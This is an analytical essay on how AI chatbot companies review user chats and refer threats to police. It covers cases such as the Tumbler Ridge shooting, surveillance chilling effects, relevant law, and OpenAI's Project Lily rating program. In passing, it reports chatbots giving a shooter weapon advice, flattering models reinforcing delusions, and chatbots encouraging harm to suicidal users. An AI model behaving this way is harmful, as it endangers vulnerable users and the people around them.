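A company would also struggle to measure its error rates. It usually learns that it missed someone only after an attack. If the police visit a user and find nothing, they may never tell the company, and even if they do, finding nothing does not prove that there was no plan.

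### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and a teacher before killing herself.

OpenAI's software had flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, after conversations about gun violence. The company has confirmed that it considered reporting her, concluded that there was no imminent and credible plan to hurt others, and banned the account instead. Dupré cites a Wall Street Journal report that several staff who read the conversations had urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities. OpenAI later admitted that she had opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. It contacted the police after the shooting.

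In April, the local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines (2026), published a letter in which Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not told the police about the banned account. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the letter was real but declined to comment further.

Other claims about the case remain allegations. Families of the victims have sued OpenAI, and in September the government of British Columbia sued the company and Altman, accusing them of failing to prevent the attack. The Dominican Republic Post article cites reports that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on using a shotgun at close range. On October 14, American authorities charged a man from Washington State with conspiring with her to plan the attack. No court has yet ruled on the lawsuits or the charge.

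In hindsight, OpenAI clearly should have reported the account, but its reviewers were judging descriptions of gun violence in June 2025, eight months before the attack. They may have correctly applied the company's rule, which required the danger to be imminent, in which case the rule was at fault. OpenAI has not published how many other users it banned for similar conversations, or how many of them went on to hurt anyone, so outsiders cannot tell how clearly this account stood out.

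A report might not have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to find her, take the conversations seriously, and have the legal power to act. But a report would have given them a chance to intervene. Banning her didn't alert anyone outside OpenAI that she might be dangerous, and it didn't keep her off ChatGPT.

OpenAI said it was cautious about reporting users because a police interrogation can be very distressing for someone who has done nothing wrong. Marple believes it was also cautious because a company that reports a user hands over evidence of how its own product responded, which may be embarrassing. He argues that the police should decide whether a threat is credible. Zadig similarly says that staff cannot know what is happening "behind the keyboard" and have an ethical obligation to act even if the user turns out not to be serious.

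If companies followed that advice, they would move toward the more lenient reviewers in the example, who report more planners and many more innocent people. OpenAI seems to have moved some way in that direction. According to AIChief, the company responded to the shooting by promising more flexible criteria for referrals and a direct line to Canadian police.

### What happened to people the companies reported

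OpenAI cites a case in Brazil as an example of a referral that made a difference. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes news reports about it. A 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the police arrested him.

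The farmer was released on August 13, 2026, after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the omission matters because the replies could show whether he and the chatbot were writing a story, whether it tried to talk him out of it, or whether it encouraged him. Without them, investigators could think the conversation was more or less dangerous than it was.

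Anthropic's first publicly known case that year concerned a threat to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. On a Friday in August, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Amodei as his target. Brinsa reports that Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told the San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. By September 4, the police had not arrested him and prosecutors had not charged him.

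Anthropic may still have been right to report him, since the threat named a person and a weapon, and reviewers could not see whether he owned one. But the company was judging a threat against its own staff, which may have made it more willing to report him than if he had threatened a stranger. The delay of nearly four days also suggests that referrals are too slow for emergencies.

About six weeks later, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude at 5:10 on a Saturday morning that she would shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and the company's reviewers considered the threat credible enough to report. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that deputies arrested her and that she faces a charge of making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony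 in Florida. The available reports do not mention a verdict.

According to the sheriff, the woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. People write in diaries about violence they never intend to commit, and they are more likely to do so when they believe nobody is reading. The same belief may also lead someone with a real plan to describe it openly. A reviewer cannot tell from the words alone whether the writer intends to act.

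The clearest outcome so far is Darren Zhou's guilty plea over the threats to his former girlfriend. Besides the chats, the police had the anonymous messages he had sent her as evidence.

Some warnings come too late to act on. Dupré describes chat logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. In his last message before the shooting, he asked ChatGPT how to switch off his gun's safety. Human reviewers could not have responded to that message in time, so they would have had to recognize the danger in his earlier conversations, which covered mass violence and whether a shooting at the university would make the news.

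### Over 200 referrals in three months

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It had reported 900 million weekly users in February, so this was about one referral for every 4.5 million users.

This is a small number, but the company now seems to contact the police more often than governments ask it for conversations. Governments made 146 such requests in the first half of 2026, though the comparison is approximate because the periods differ.

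The figure is hard to interpret. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges. Bot Mutiny adds that there is no figure for an earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI also did not say how many accounts it banned or how many chats its staff read.

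Nobody can place OpenAI in the table of lenient and strict reviewers without knowing how many people its reviewers considered but decided not to report, and how many of the 200 they reported turned out to be harmless. Two hundred referrals could mean that the company reports only the most alarming cases and misses many others, or equally that few users discuss real plans with a chatbot.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news reports about the Brazilian farmer and a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The Brazilian case does not seem to be one of the 200. If the farmer left custody on August 13 after 54 days, the police arrested him around June 20, before the quarter began. Two examples are also poor evidence about the other referrals, since a company will naturally choose ones that went well.

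OpenAI made 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026 to the CyberTipline, which an American nonprofit runs to collect such reports. That is about 300 times the quarterly rate of its police referrals. The gap exists partly because software can check an image's digital fingerprint against a list of known images, while no such list exists for intentions. The law also requires American companies to report apparent child exploitation when they become aware of it, but lets them choose whether to report a threat of violence.

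OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and a new edition every six months. The report will include anonymized examples and data the company considers relevant. OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or the share that proved unfounded, which would be among the most useful numbers.

### The therapist's duty to protect

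Therapists have faced this problem for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

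In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled in Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. The duty applies when a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone. Reasonable care may mean warning that person, telling the police or taking other steps. Many American states later adopted some version of the rule, and others only permit therapists to give a warning.

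In both this case and Tumbler Ridge, someone confided violent thoughts in what felt like private, the listener had reason for concern, and no one warned the victims. The older case also shows that a police report may not be enough, because the psychologist did make one.

But a therapist knows the patient and can ask him whether he owns a gun or means what he has just said. A reviewer at OpenAI reads text from an account that may not carry the person's real name, and does not join the conversation to ask. Therapists also have professional standards, and a court can examine whether a therapist met them. No comparable standards exist for people who review chats.

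The therapist also has more ways to respond. They can see a patient more often, involve the family or arrange hospital treatment. A company usually bans the user, which ends its contact with a possibly dangerous person and alerts nobody. Even if the company wanted to warn the person in danger, it might know them only as "my ex" or "my landlord".

Scale weakens the comparison further. A therapist with 40 patients might face a serious threat a few times in a career, and can think about each one carefully. If a company applied the same duty to 900 million users, most of the people its software flagged would be harmless. Therapists also hear threats during treatment without searching for them, but a company that had to find every threat would have to scan everyone's conversations.

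In one respect, though, a chatbot company should perhaps have a heavier duty than a therapist. Poddar's psychologist did not help him plan the killing, but if a chatbot explains how to use a weapon, its maker has contributed to the danger. The maker's obligation to act then no longer depends on the comparison with therapy. Several current disputes about ChatGPT depend on both what the chatbot contributed and the company's failure to warn.

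### What the law requires

American law generally bars technology companies from giving users' private communications to others, under rules from the early days of email. The Star describes two main exceptions besides a judge's permission, one for images of child exploitation and one for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. In an emergency the company may tell the police, but federal law does not require it to. OpenAI could therefore have reported Van Rootselaar if it had judged the danger an emergency, and it broke no general federal reporting rule when it decided otherwise.

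Marple wants Congress to go further and require chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do when a transaction may involve a crime. American financial institutions file millions of these reports a year, and that volume is a reason for caution. Mike German, a former FBI agent, told The New York Times that more reports from chatbot companies might overwhelm the police, who can do little with late or vague information.

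Zadig's objection rests on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but does not usually apply to a company that checks its own service for its own reasons. If the law forced companies to search for threats, courts might treat them as agents of the government. Their searches without a warrant could then be unlawful, and defendants could try to have the evidence thrown out. A law that required companies to report only the threats they had already noticed would be less open to this objection, but it would give them a reason not to look for threats.

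Civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes has other reasons for opposing a duty to look for dangerous conversations. She told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system was probably "a bridge too far", though she found it hard to dismiss the worry that chatbots make mass killings easier to plan.

Prosecutors are pressing companies to act voluntarily. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on December 3. They asked the companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms, and to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. Crisis teams would suit suicidal users better than the police would. The prosecutors also complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of reporting users who indicate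 a plan to harm others. OpenAI says it notifies the police of imminent and credible threats, but it sets that threshold itself and can change it.

Canada has proposed the most specific rules. Its government presented Bill C-34 in June 2026. According to the government's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to immediately available human support. This first step would be the same in both cases.

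Companies would notify the police only about danger to others. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when companies should tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police that someone may kill or seriously harm another person. Guidelines are weaker than a fixed duty, but they would let the commission, rather than the companies, set the threshold. Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* notes that services would also have to be open about their reporting thresholds in a crisis. That would fill the gap Brinsa identified at Anthropic.

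Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* puts the proposed administrative fines at up to 10 million dollars or 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Neilson, in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argues that fines this large would make companies too cautious, to the detriment of their users. Neilson works for a Canadian group that is campaigning against the bill, but a company that could be fined for missing a threat and not for a mistaken report would have good reason to report more people. The government responds that the bill would not require services to monitor proactively for all harmful content, and that the regulator would have to consider users' freedom of expression. Still, it is hard to see how a chatbot could interrupt a dangerous conversation unless software were checking every conversation for danger.

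The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to tell the authorities promptly if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The same law forbids governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor users. Lawyers disagree about whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting, so it is unclear whether the reporting duty covers these conversations.

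Courts may change companies' behavior before any legislature does. If the families from Tumbler Ridge win, every chatbot company will know that banning a user without reporting them to the police could cost it a great deal of money. The man in San Francisco who said he was joking has no comparable claim that would make a company hesitate to report someone, and neither do most people who are mistakenly reported.

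## How knowing about monitoring changes what people say

A company that checks chats for danger has to decide how plainly to tell its users. In the experiment with Ellie, people who believed a person was listening were more guarded. If chatbot users react the same way, a clear notice that staff may read their chats would stop some people from confiding, including some the company hopes to find. If the company gives no clear notice, they would keep confiding, but only because they are wrong about who can see their chats.

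Companies such as OpenAI and Google mention human review in their policies. But consumers rarely read privacy policies, as *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* points out, so a company can give notice in the legal sense without changing what most users believe.

The chilling effect is when people say or ask less because they believe someone is watching. The downside of a monitoring notice that people take in depends on how strong this effect is. The best-known attempts to measure it predate present-day chatbots.

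### Wikipedia after the Snowden revelations

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described mass internet surveillance, including a program called PRISM. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might make them look suspicious. He chose 48 articles that matched the Department of Homeland Security's list of terms related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb", and tracked their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014.

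Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after. The gap between the lines at the time of the revelations gave an estimated sudden drop of about 850,000 views, almost 30 percent of the total for May 2013. The page on Hamas distorted this result because its views soared during fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014. Without that page, the drop was just under 20 percent. Views had been rising by about 30,000 a month before the revelations, and afterward they fell by about 33,000 a month.

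Wikipedia might have been losing readers for other reasons, so Penney compared the 31 terrorism articles that survey respondents had rated most sensitive with 25 articles about security agencies, which readers had less reason to avoid. The terrorism articles lost more than 25 percent of their views at the break, while views of the security agency articles barely changed.

The Justice Department later challenged this finding in court. Penney had submitted a version of his analysis in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and the department hired a statistician to respond. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, objected that views had peaked in April and were already falling in May, before the public had heard of PRISM. He suggested that the Boston Marathon bombing might explain the April peak. Penney's model allows only one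 break, in June, so it would attribute to the revelations a fall that began earlier. Salzberg also argued that views of the comparison articles had not risen and fallen with those of the terrorism articles before June, and that views up to 2018 showed no long-term decline.

Salzberg was working for the defendant and offered no model of his own, but his point about timing is serious. The downward trend is also hard to interpret because, as The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) notes, Penney counted only desktop visits, which phone visits were gradually replacing. But a gradual switch to phones would not cause a sudden drop in June. The data are consistent with a real chill in the summer of 2013, but its size is uncertain and the case for a permanent one is weak.

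### Searches and privacy tools

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker looked for the same effect in Google searches. According to The Signpost, searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5 percent. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the change small but definite, and noted that it appeared only in the United States, while searches in general kept increasing.

Marthews and Tucker (2017) concluded in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* that mass surveillance programs have a meaningful chilling effect. Tucker had acknowledged many reasons to expect no effect, in a note that Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. One reason is that mass surveillance singles nobody out. As Marthews and Tucker put it, a driver may panic at the sight of a parked police car yet ignore a program that collects everyone's data.

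People did much less to protect themselves. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* followed American web users from May 2013 to January 2014. Visits to web pages about privacy rose by 4 percent in the first week and then fell below their original level. Use of Tor, a network that hides what people do online, rose by up to 10 percent for a few weeks, or at most 15,000 extra users. People searched for topics related to PRISM far less than for the birth of a British prince that July.

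These results do not contradict the drop in searches, because installing new software takes effort and not searching takes none. Avoidance matters more for a chatbot company, because a worried user can protect a secret by leaving it out, without learning about encryption or changing any settings.

The percentages themselves do not apply to chatbots. Someone in distress may badly want a reply and accept more risk to get one than a reader who usually loses little by skipping an article about dirty bombs. But a confession reveals far more than a page view, so people have more to fear.

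### What chatbot users do when reminded of privacy

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tells a random half of a chatbot's users that staff may read their chats and compares what the two halves disclose. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* comes fairly close, but it varied whether the chatbot claimed to remember people, not who might read the conversation.

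Notices can change how people respond to a chatbot in other ways. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot persuaded people less if they had first read a notice that it would try to persuade them. Of the 497 people who saw this notice, 79 percent recalled it correctly. Another group saw only a label identifying the chatbot as AI. Nearly all of them recalled it, but it added little, since 98 percent of people who saw no notice also knew they were talking to an AI. Human review would be news to many users, which is a reason to expect a notice about it to matter more than an AI label.

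Knowing about monitoring may have little effect on what people say. Penney reviews research on the "privacy paradox", the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how they behave online. In one study, most Facebook users disclosed a great deal despite knowing the risks. In an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert, the risk of public exposure online did not reduce embarrassing behavior. Some scholars also expect any chilling effect to fade as people get used to surveillance. Users may likewise stop reading a warning that appears above every chat.

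In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use a simulated version of ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, such as summarizing emails and searching a lease. The researchers had planted names, Social Security numbers and other personal details in the documents and did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. In the first session, eight of the ten showed no sign of thinking about privacy.

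In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain identifying details and offered to remove or disguise them. Of the nine students who tried to send such details, three hid all of them, five hid some and one hid none. Their reasons were mostly practical. They kept details they thought the chatbot needed, and one said he would not normally hide anything but the panel made it easy. Four students noticed or suspected that the panel had missed sensitive information, such as a bank account number, and did nothing about it.

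The panel clearly got the students' attention, but they used it for only one session, so the study cannot show whether they would have learned to ignore it. The secrets were also not their own. The panel let them hide a name and still finish the task, whereas someone who wants advice about an affair has to mention the affair.

People who regularly confide in chatbots seem to make the same distinction between what they disclose and what identifies them. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of AI companions, aged 18 to 44, most of whom used an app called Replika. Many trusted the companion but distrusted the company behind it, or had given up worrying about the company. One doubted that deleting a chat would remove the company's copy. Yet participants talked to their companions about their health, families and finances. To protect themselves, some gave false names, used a separate email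 address or refused to share photos. One participant reasoned that nobody could trace text back to its writer, but that a face was different.

A false name doesn't guarantee anonymity, since a detailed story can still identify its writer. But if many people believe it does, a notice about human review might lead them to hide who they are before they hide what troubles them. That would preserve much of their candor but make it harder to send help to someone in danger.

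Researchers who interview people by chatbot have tried to let them speak candidly without identifying themselves. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), 188 people answered a chatbot's questions on a sensitive topic, and some could edit the transcript before submitting it. Those who edited with an AI tool's help disclosed fewer identifying details, and data quality did not decline. A chatbot company could offer similar editing after a conversation, but its servers would already have received the original text.

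### Counting the people who stop confiding

An example with invented numbers shows what a company would need to know before announcing that it monitors chats. Suppose 1,000 users are at risk of suicide, and 600 of them confide in the chatbot when they feel unwatched. After a clear announcement, only 400 do. The software detects 80 percent of those who confide.

| | No monitoring | Announced monitoring | Secret monitoring |
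|---|---|---|---|
| Confide and receive a reply | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| Detected | 0 | 320 | 480 |
| Silent because of the announcement | 0 | 200 | 0 |

The announced system finds 320 people whom nobody would otherwise have found, but 200 others no longer receive any reply. Let v be the average benefit of detecting someone and r the average benefit of an ordinary reply from the chatbot. Compared with no monitoring, the gain is

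320v − 200r.

Monitoring therefore helps if v is more than 0.625 times r. That sounds easy to achieve, but detection by itself does nothing for anyone. Its benefit depends on the share of detected people who then get useful help (q), how much that help is worth (B), and the harm that the intervention does to everyone detected (c), such as a frightening visit from the police:

v = qB − c.

Suppose a reply is worth 1 unit, useful help is worth 10, and each intervention does 0.5 units of harm. If 20 percent of the detected people get useful help, the average net benefit per detected person, v, is 1.5, and the net effect of monitoring is a gain of 280 units. If only 5 percent do, v is zero and the net effect is a loss of 200 units. The break-even rate is about 11 percent. At the 20 percent rate, monitoring would still help if 300 people fell silent instead of 200, but at 5 percent it would do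 harm if even one person did.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Three-quarters of the whole sample found their conversations helpful often or very often, which suggests that r is usually positive. But among those with active suicidal thoughts, two-thirds said a chatbot had at some point encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an ungrounded belief, so some people may be no worse off without the chatbot's replies.

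Many of the 200 probably would not talk to a person instead. In the survey, 62 percent had turned to AI partly because they did not want to burden or worry someone, and 40 percent had nobody they trusted to talk to.

Displaying a referral may do little to make people follow up on it. People whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support were not detectably more likely to have contacted a professional. Those whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of having contacted someone they trusted. These are correlations, and people who already had friends to call may have been more likely to receive or remember such suggestions.

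Secret monitoring looks best in the table because it detects 480 people and deters nobody from disclosing. But it works only while users wrongly believe that their chats aren't monitored, and every news report of an arrest after a chat weakens that belief. People who learn about monitoring this way may also trust the company less than if it had told them. Users in the survey rated the importance of openness about the limits of privacy at 4.34 out of 5, above emotional warmth.

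After the notice, a company would see 400 people mention suicide instead of 600, and could easily mistake this for a fall in the number of people in danger. Its software would still detect 80 percent of those who confided. To measure the notice's effect, the company could show it to a random group of users first and compare their conversations with everyone else's.

### Who falls silent first

The example treats all 1,000 people alike, but those with the most to lose from exposure have the most reason to stop. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 21 percent had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One feared that if they were admitted to hospital, nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. If a notice says the company may alert the authorities, someone in that position faces the same danger they turned to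 the chatbot to avoid.

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six ways a chatbot could respond to someone who admits to thinking about suicide. Three responses involved crisis resources or a handoff to a human, and three kept the conversation going. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked the first three an average of 1.30 places higher than the other three. Among people with at least two signs of serious risk, the difference was only 0.07. Across the sample, 22 percent ranked immediate connection to a human first and 25 percent ranked it last. Because participants were responding to an imagined exchange, these rankings do not show that anyone would stop confiding, but they do suggest that people at serious risk, whom a company most wants to reach, are less eager than others for it to step in.

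Whether people with a stigmatized condition keep disclosing may depend on who can read the chat. Chiu and Foote's participants felt safe partly because an AI companion has no connection to their friends and could not gossip. A reviewer in another city has no connection to their friends either. Someone with HIV might therefore tolerate that reviewer but stop writing if the monitoring notice left open whether an employer or insurer could see the chat.

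People who fear the police have a more definite reason to stay silent, perhaps even when they need help. A woman who lacks legal residence, for example, may not mention that her partner beats her. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), which models how people weigh speaking out against the risk of punishment, cites research in which personal legal threats and certain government surveillance silenced people more than laws describing what the authorities would tolerate. It also describes how Twitter users in Hong Kong deleted old posts and avoided political subjects after a new national security law. By that logic, a notice that mentions the police would discourage disclosure more than one that mentions only software, even if the company treated the chats identically.

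People planning to hurt others have the strongest reason to keep quiet. Their silence has some benefit, because a planner who stops asking a chatbot about weapons also stops getting answers. In the example's terms, r is negative for them. But they may move to a sealed chat or a model on their own computer, where no company can detect them. Announced monitoring would then mostly catch people who are impulsive, careless or unaware of the notice, along with those who never meant what they wrote.

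The total number of people detected can hide all of this. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people at risk are in the gravest danger. If they stop confiding at the same rate as the rest, 40 of them still confide and the software detects 32. If they are more afraid and only 20 still confide, it detects 16. The company would count 320 detections in both cases, as long as enough of the others keep confiding.

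## Whether people should read the logs

Companies have people read chat logs for three purposes. Raters compare a chatbot's replies so that the company can train a better model. Safety reviewers decide whether a flagged user is dangerous or has broken the rules. Researchers and auditors check whether the company's software works, for example whether it sorts and flags conversations correctly. A notice that staff may read chats could refer to any of these, from checking whether ChatGPT uses too many emojis to deciding whether to call the police. Each purpose needs different data and a different justification.

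| Purpose | Chats the reader needs | Must the company know whose they are? | Can it ask for consent first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating replies | A varied sample of ordinary chats | No | Yes |
| Judging safety flags | The flagged chat and others by the same user | Yes, to ban or report the user | No, because a dangerous user would refuse |
| Research or audit | A small random sample | No | Often, though volunteers may differ from other users |

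The danger to Darren Zhou's former girlfriend justified reading his chats, but it doesn't justify a company letting a contractor read about a stranger's divorce to improve the chatbot's tone. Better replies may be worth some loss of privacy, but the company has to make that case separately.

### Project Lily

In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, published by the news site 404 Media on September 14, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the replies. Cox drew on leaked internal documents and users' prompts.

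Hipertextual's *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (2026) describes the task in which a contractor reads what the user wrote, summarizes what the user seems to want, and evaluates four replies to the same prompt. The contractor marks at least three passages in each reply and explains what is good or bad about them. Scores run from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly needs improvement).

Much of the work concerns tone. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), reviewers look for condescension, "AI-speak", emojis and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). ChatGPT is allowed to say that it found some information, but not that it likes something "as a chef". One reviewer called the work, which paid more than $50 an hour, "very rote" and complained that the instructions kept changing and often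 contradicted one another. Contradictory instructions make the ratings less consistent, which weakens the case for exposing people's chats to reviewers.

Reducing flattery matters more than removing emojis. Cox mentions lawsuits that partly blame an overly flattering model, GPT-4o, for several suicides. A chatbot that agrees with everything may confirm a user's delusions, or their belief that nobody cares about them. Project Lily could therefore protect the people whose chats would be most painful to expose.

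Contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before they see a prompt. The company acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that contractors can also see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. Contractors may need it to judge a personalized reply, but it also reveals things the user did not write in that conversation.

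How many conversations the contractors read is not public. If 300 people each read 20 a day, 250 days a year, they would read 1.5 million a year. Even if every conversation came from a different person, that would be only one in 600 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The risk to any one user would be small, but many people would still have had a conversation read without knowing it.

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats. Constantin reports that the company did not answer at first and pointed to a help page after the article came out. In the December 2026 version of that page, OpenAI says that staff and service providers may access content to improve its models, and warns users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used". Hipertextual's claim that OpenAI has never said explicitly that people read conversations is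 too strong for this version. But users have to find the page, and its mention of "a limited number" of authorized people does not suggest hundreds of contractors.

Like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use human review to improve their models. Anthropic confirmed its own practice to 404 Media.

### The voice assistant recordings of 2019

Technology companies had faced a similar dispute seven years earlier. In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people to listen to recordings from its voice assistant, Alexa. In July, a contractor for Google gave more than 1,000 recordings to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, which identified some of the speakers. Later that month, The Guardian reported that contractors for Apple's assistant, Siri, regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex.

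The companies changed their practices within weeks. Apple suspended the reviews, apologized, and said that in future it would use recordings only from people who opted in, and only its own employees would listen to them. Google paused its reviews in Europe, and Amazon let users opt out.

Many of the worst recordings came from devices that had switched on by accident, so the speakers had not meant to send anything. Chatbot users type their messages deliberately, which makes human review easier to defend. But a long conversation about someone's marriage usually reveals more than a few seconds of overheard speech. The surprise is also much the same in both cases, because people knew they were using a machine but did not know that a person might be listening or reading.

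Google now uses people's audio and live recordings to improve its services only with their consent, but reviewers may read typed chats unless the user changes a setting. It is hard to see why only spoken confessions should need permission. Apple's decision suggests that a large company can make human review opt-in, though it does not show how much quality the company gave up.

### What European law requires companies to tell users

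Under European law, a company that hides usernames from contractors may still have to tell users about the contractors. The leading ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned the failure of a Spanish bank. An EU agency had collected comments from shareholders and creditors and sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that the agency had not told people Deloitte would receive their comments.

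Constantin reports that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in September 2025 that an organization collecting data must inform people before any transfer. This duty depends on what that organization knows, not on what the recipient can work out. OpenAI knows which account a chat came from, so by this reasoning it had to tell the user about possible recipients when it collected the chat, even if no contractor could identify the writer.

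The ruling interpreted a privacy law for EU institutions, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies, has nearly identical rules. The GDPR lets a company name categories of recipients instead of each firm. OpenAI could therefore argue that "trusted service providers" is enough, and a regulator could reply that ordinary users would not understand that phrase to mean hundreds of people reading their conversations. No court has decided this question for Project Lily.

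Enforcement has been weak. Constantin cites a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024, but a Rome court had already annulled it on March 18, 2026, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports. According to PPC Land, the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the law.

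The same authority fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000 in July 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists deficient notices to users among several violations. The fine shows that the duty to notify users is enforced, but the amount is unlikely to worry a large company.

### What human readers add to software

One argument for having people read the logs is that software misses context. OpenAI says it has trained staff assess flagged chats because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing the user's intent. Reviewers usually have only the same words as the software, but they know from experience how people joke, rage and write fiction. That experience was a large advantage over a list of forbidden words, but it is a smaller one over a model that can read the whole conversation. The argument is convincing for the chats that are hardest for software to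 classify, which are a small share of the total.

Software also makes mistakes, so a company needs a way to check it that does not rely on the same software. An auditor can do much of this checking by reading a small random sample of conversations. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2 percent of conversations about medicines. An auditor who read 1,000 of those conversations, chosen at random, would probably estimate the rate at between 1 and 3 percent. Reading a million would make the estimate more precise but would rarely change what the company should do.

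Reading random users' chats is nearly useless for finding very rare dangers, though. If software had missed 90 planners among 900 million users, as in the earlier example, an auditor who read the chats of 10,000 random users would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including even one of them. The need to check software therefore supports a modest audit of common errors, but not reading large numbers of unflagged chats in the hope of finding missed attackers.

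Another argument for having people read the logs is that a model may share the faults it is supposed to find. If a company uses a flattering model to grade replies, the model may rate flattery highly. In the attack on a copy of Clio, the model that audited summaries similarly missed private details that a human reader might have noticed.

People have their own faults, however, and many like praise. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Trained raters with written criteria should be better at spotting flattery than the person receiving it, which is an argument for programs like Project Lily, as long as the criteria are consistent.

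Companies could instead have raters work on test conversations or on chats from volunteers. But invented conversations differ from real ones, and volunteers tend to hold back the chats that embarrass them most, which may be where flattery does the most damage. This is a good reason to want real conversations. Whether it justifies taking them without asking depends on how much worse a model would be if its raters saw only volunteers' chats, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

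The argument from responsibility applies mainly to safety flags. Before a company bans someone or reports them to the police, a person should make the decision and be able to explain it. The GDPR generally gives people the right not to have software alone make decisions that seriously affect them. Most flags for rare dangers are false, so a company that let its software contact the police directly would report many innocent people.

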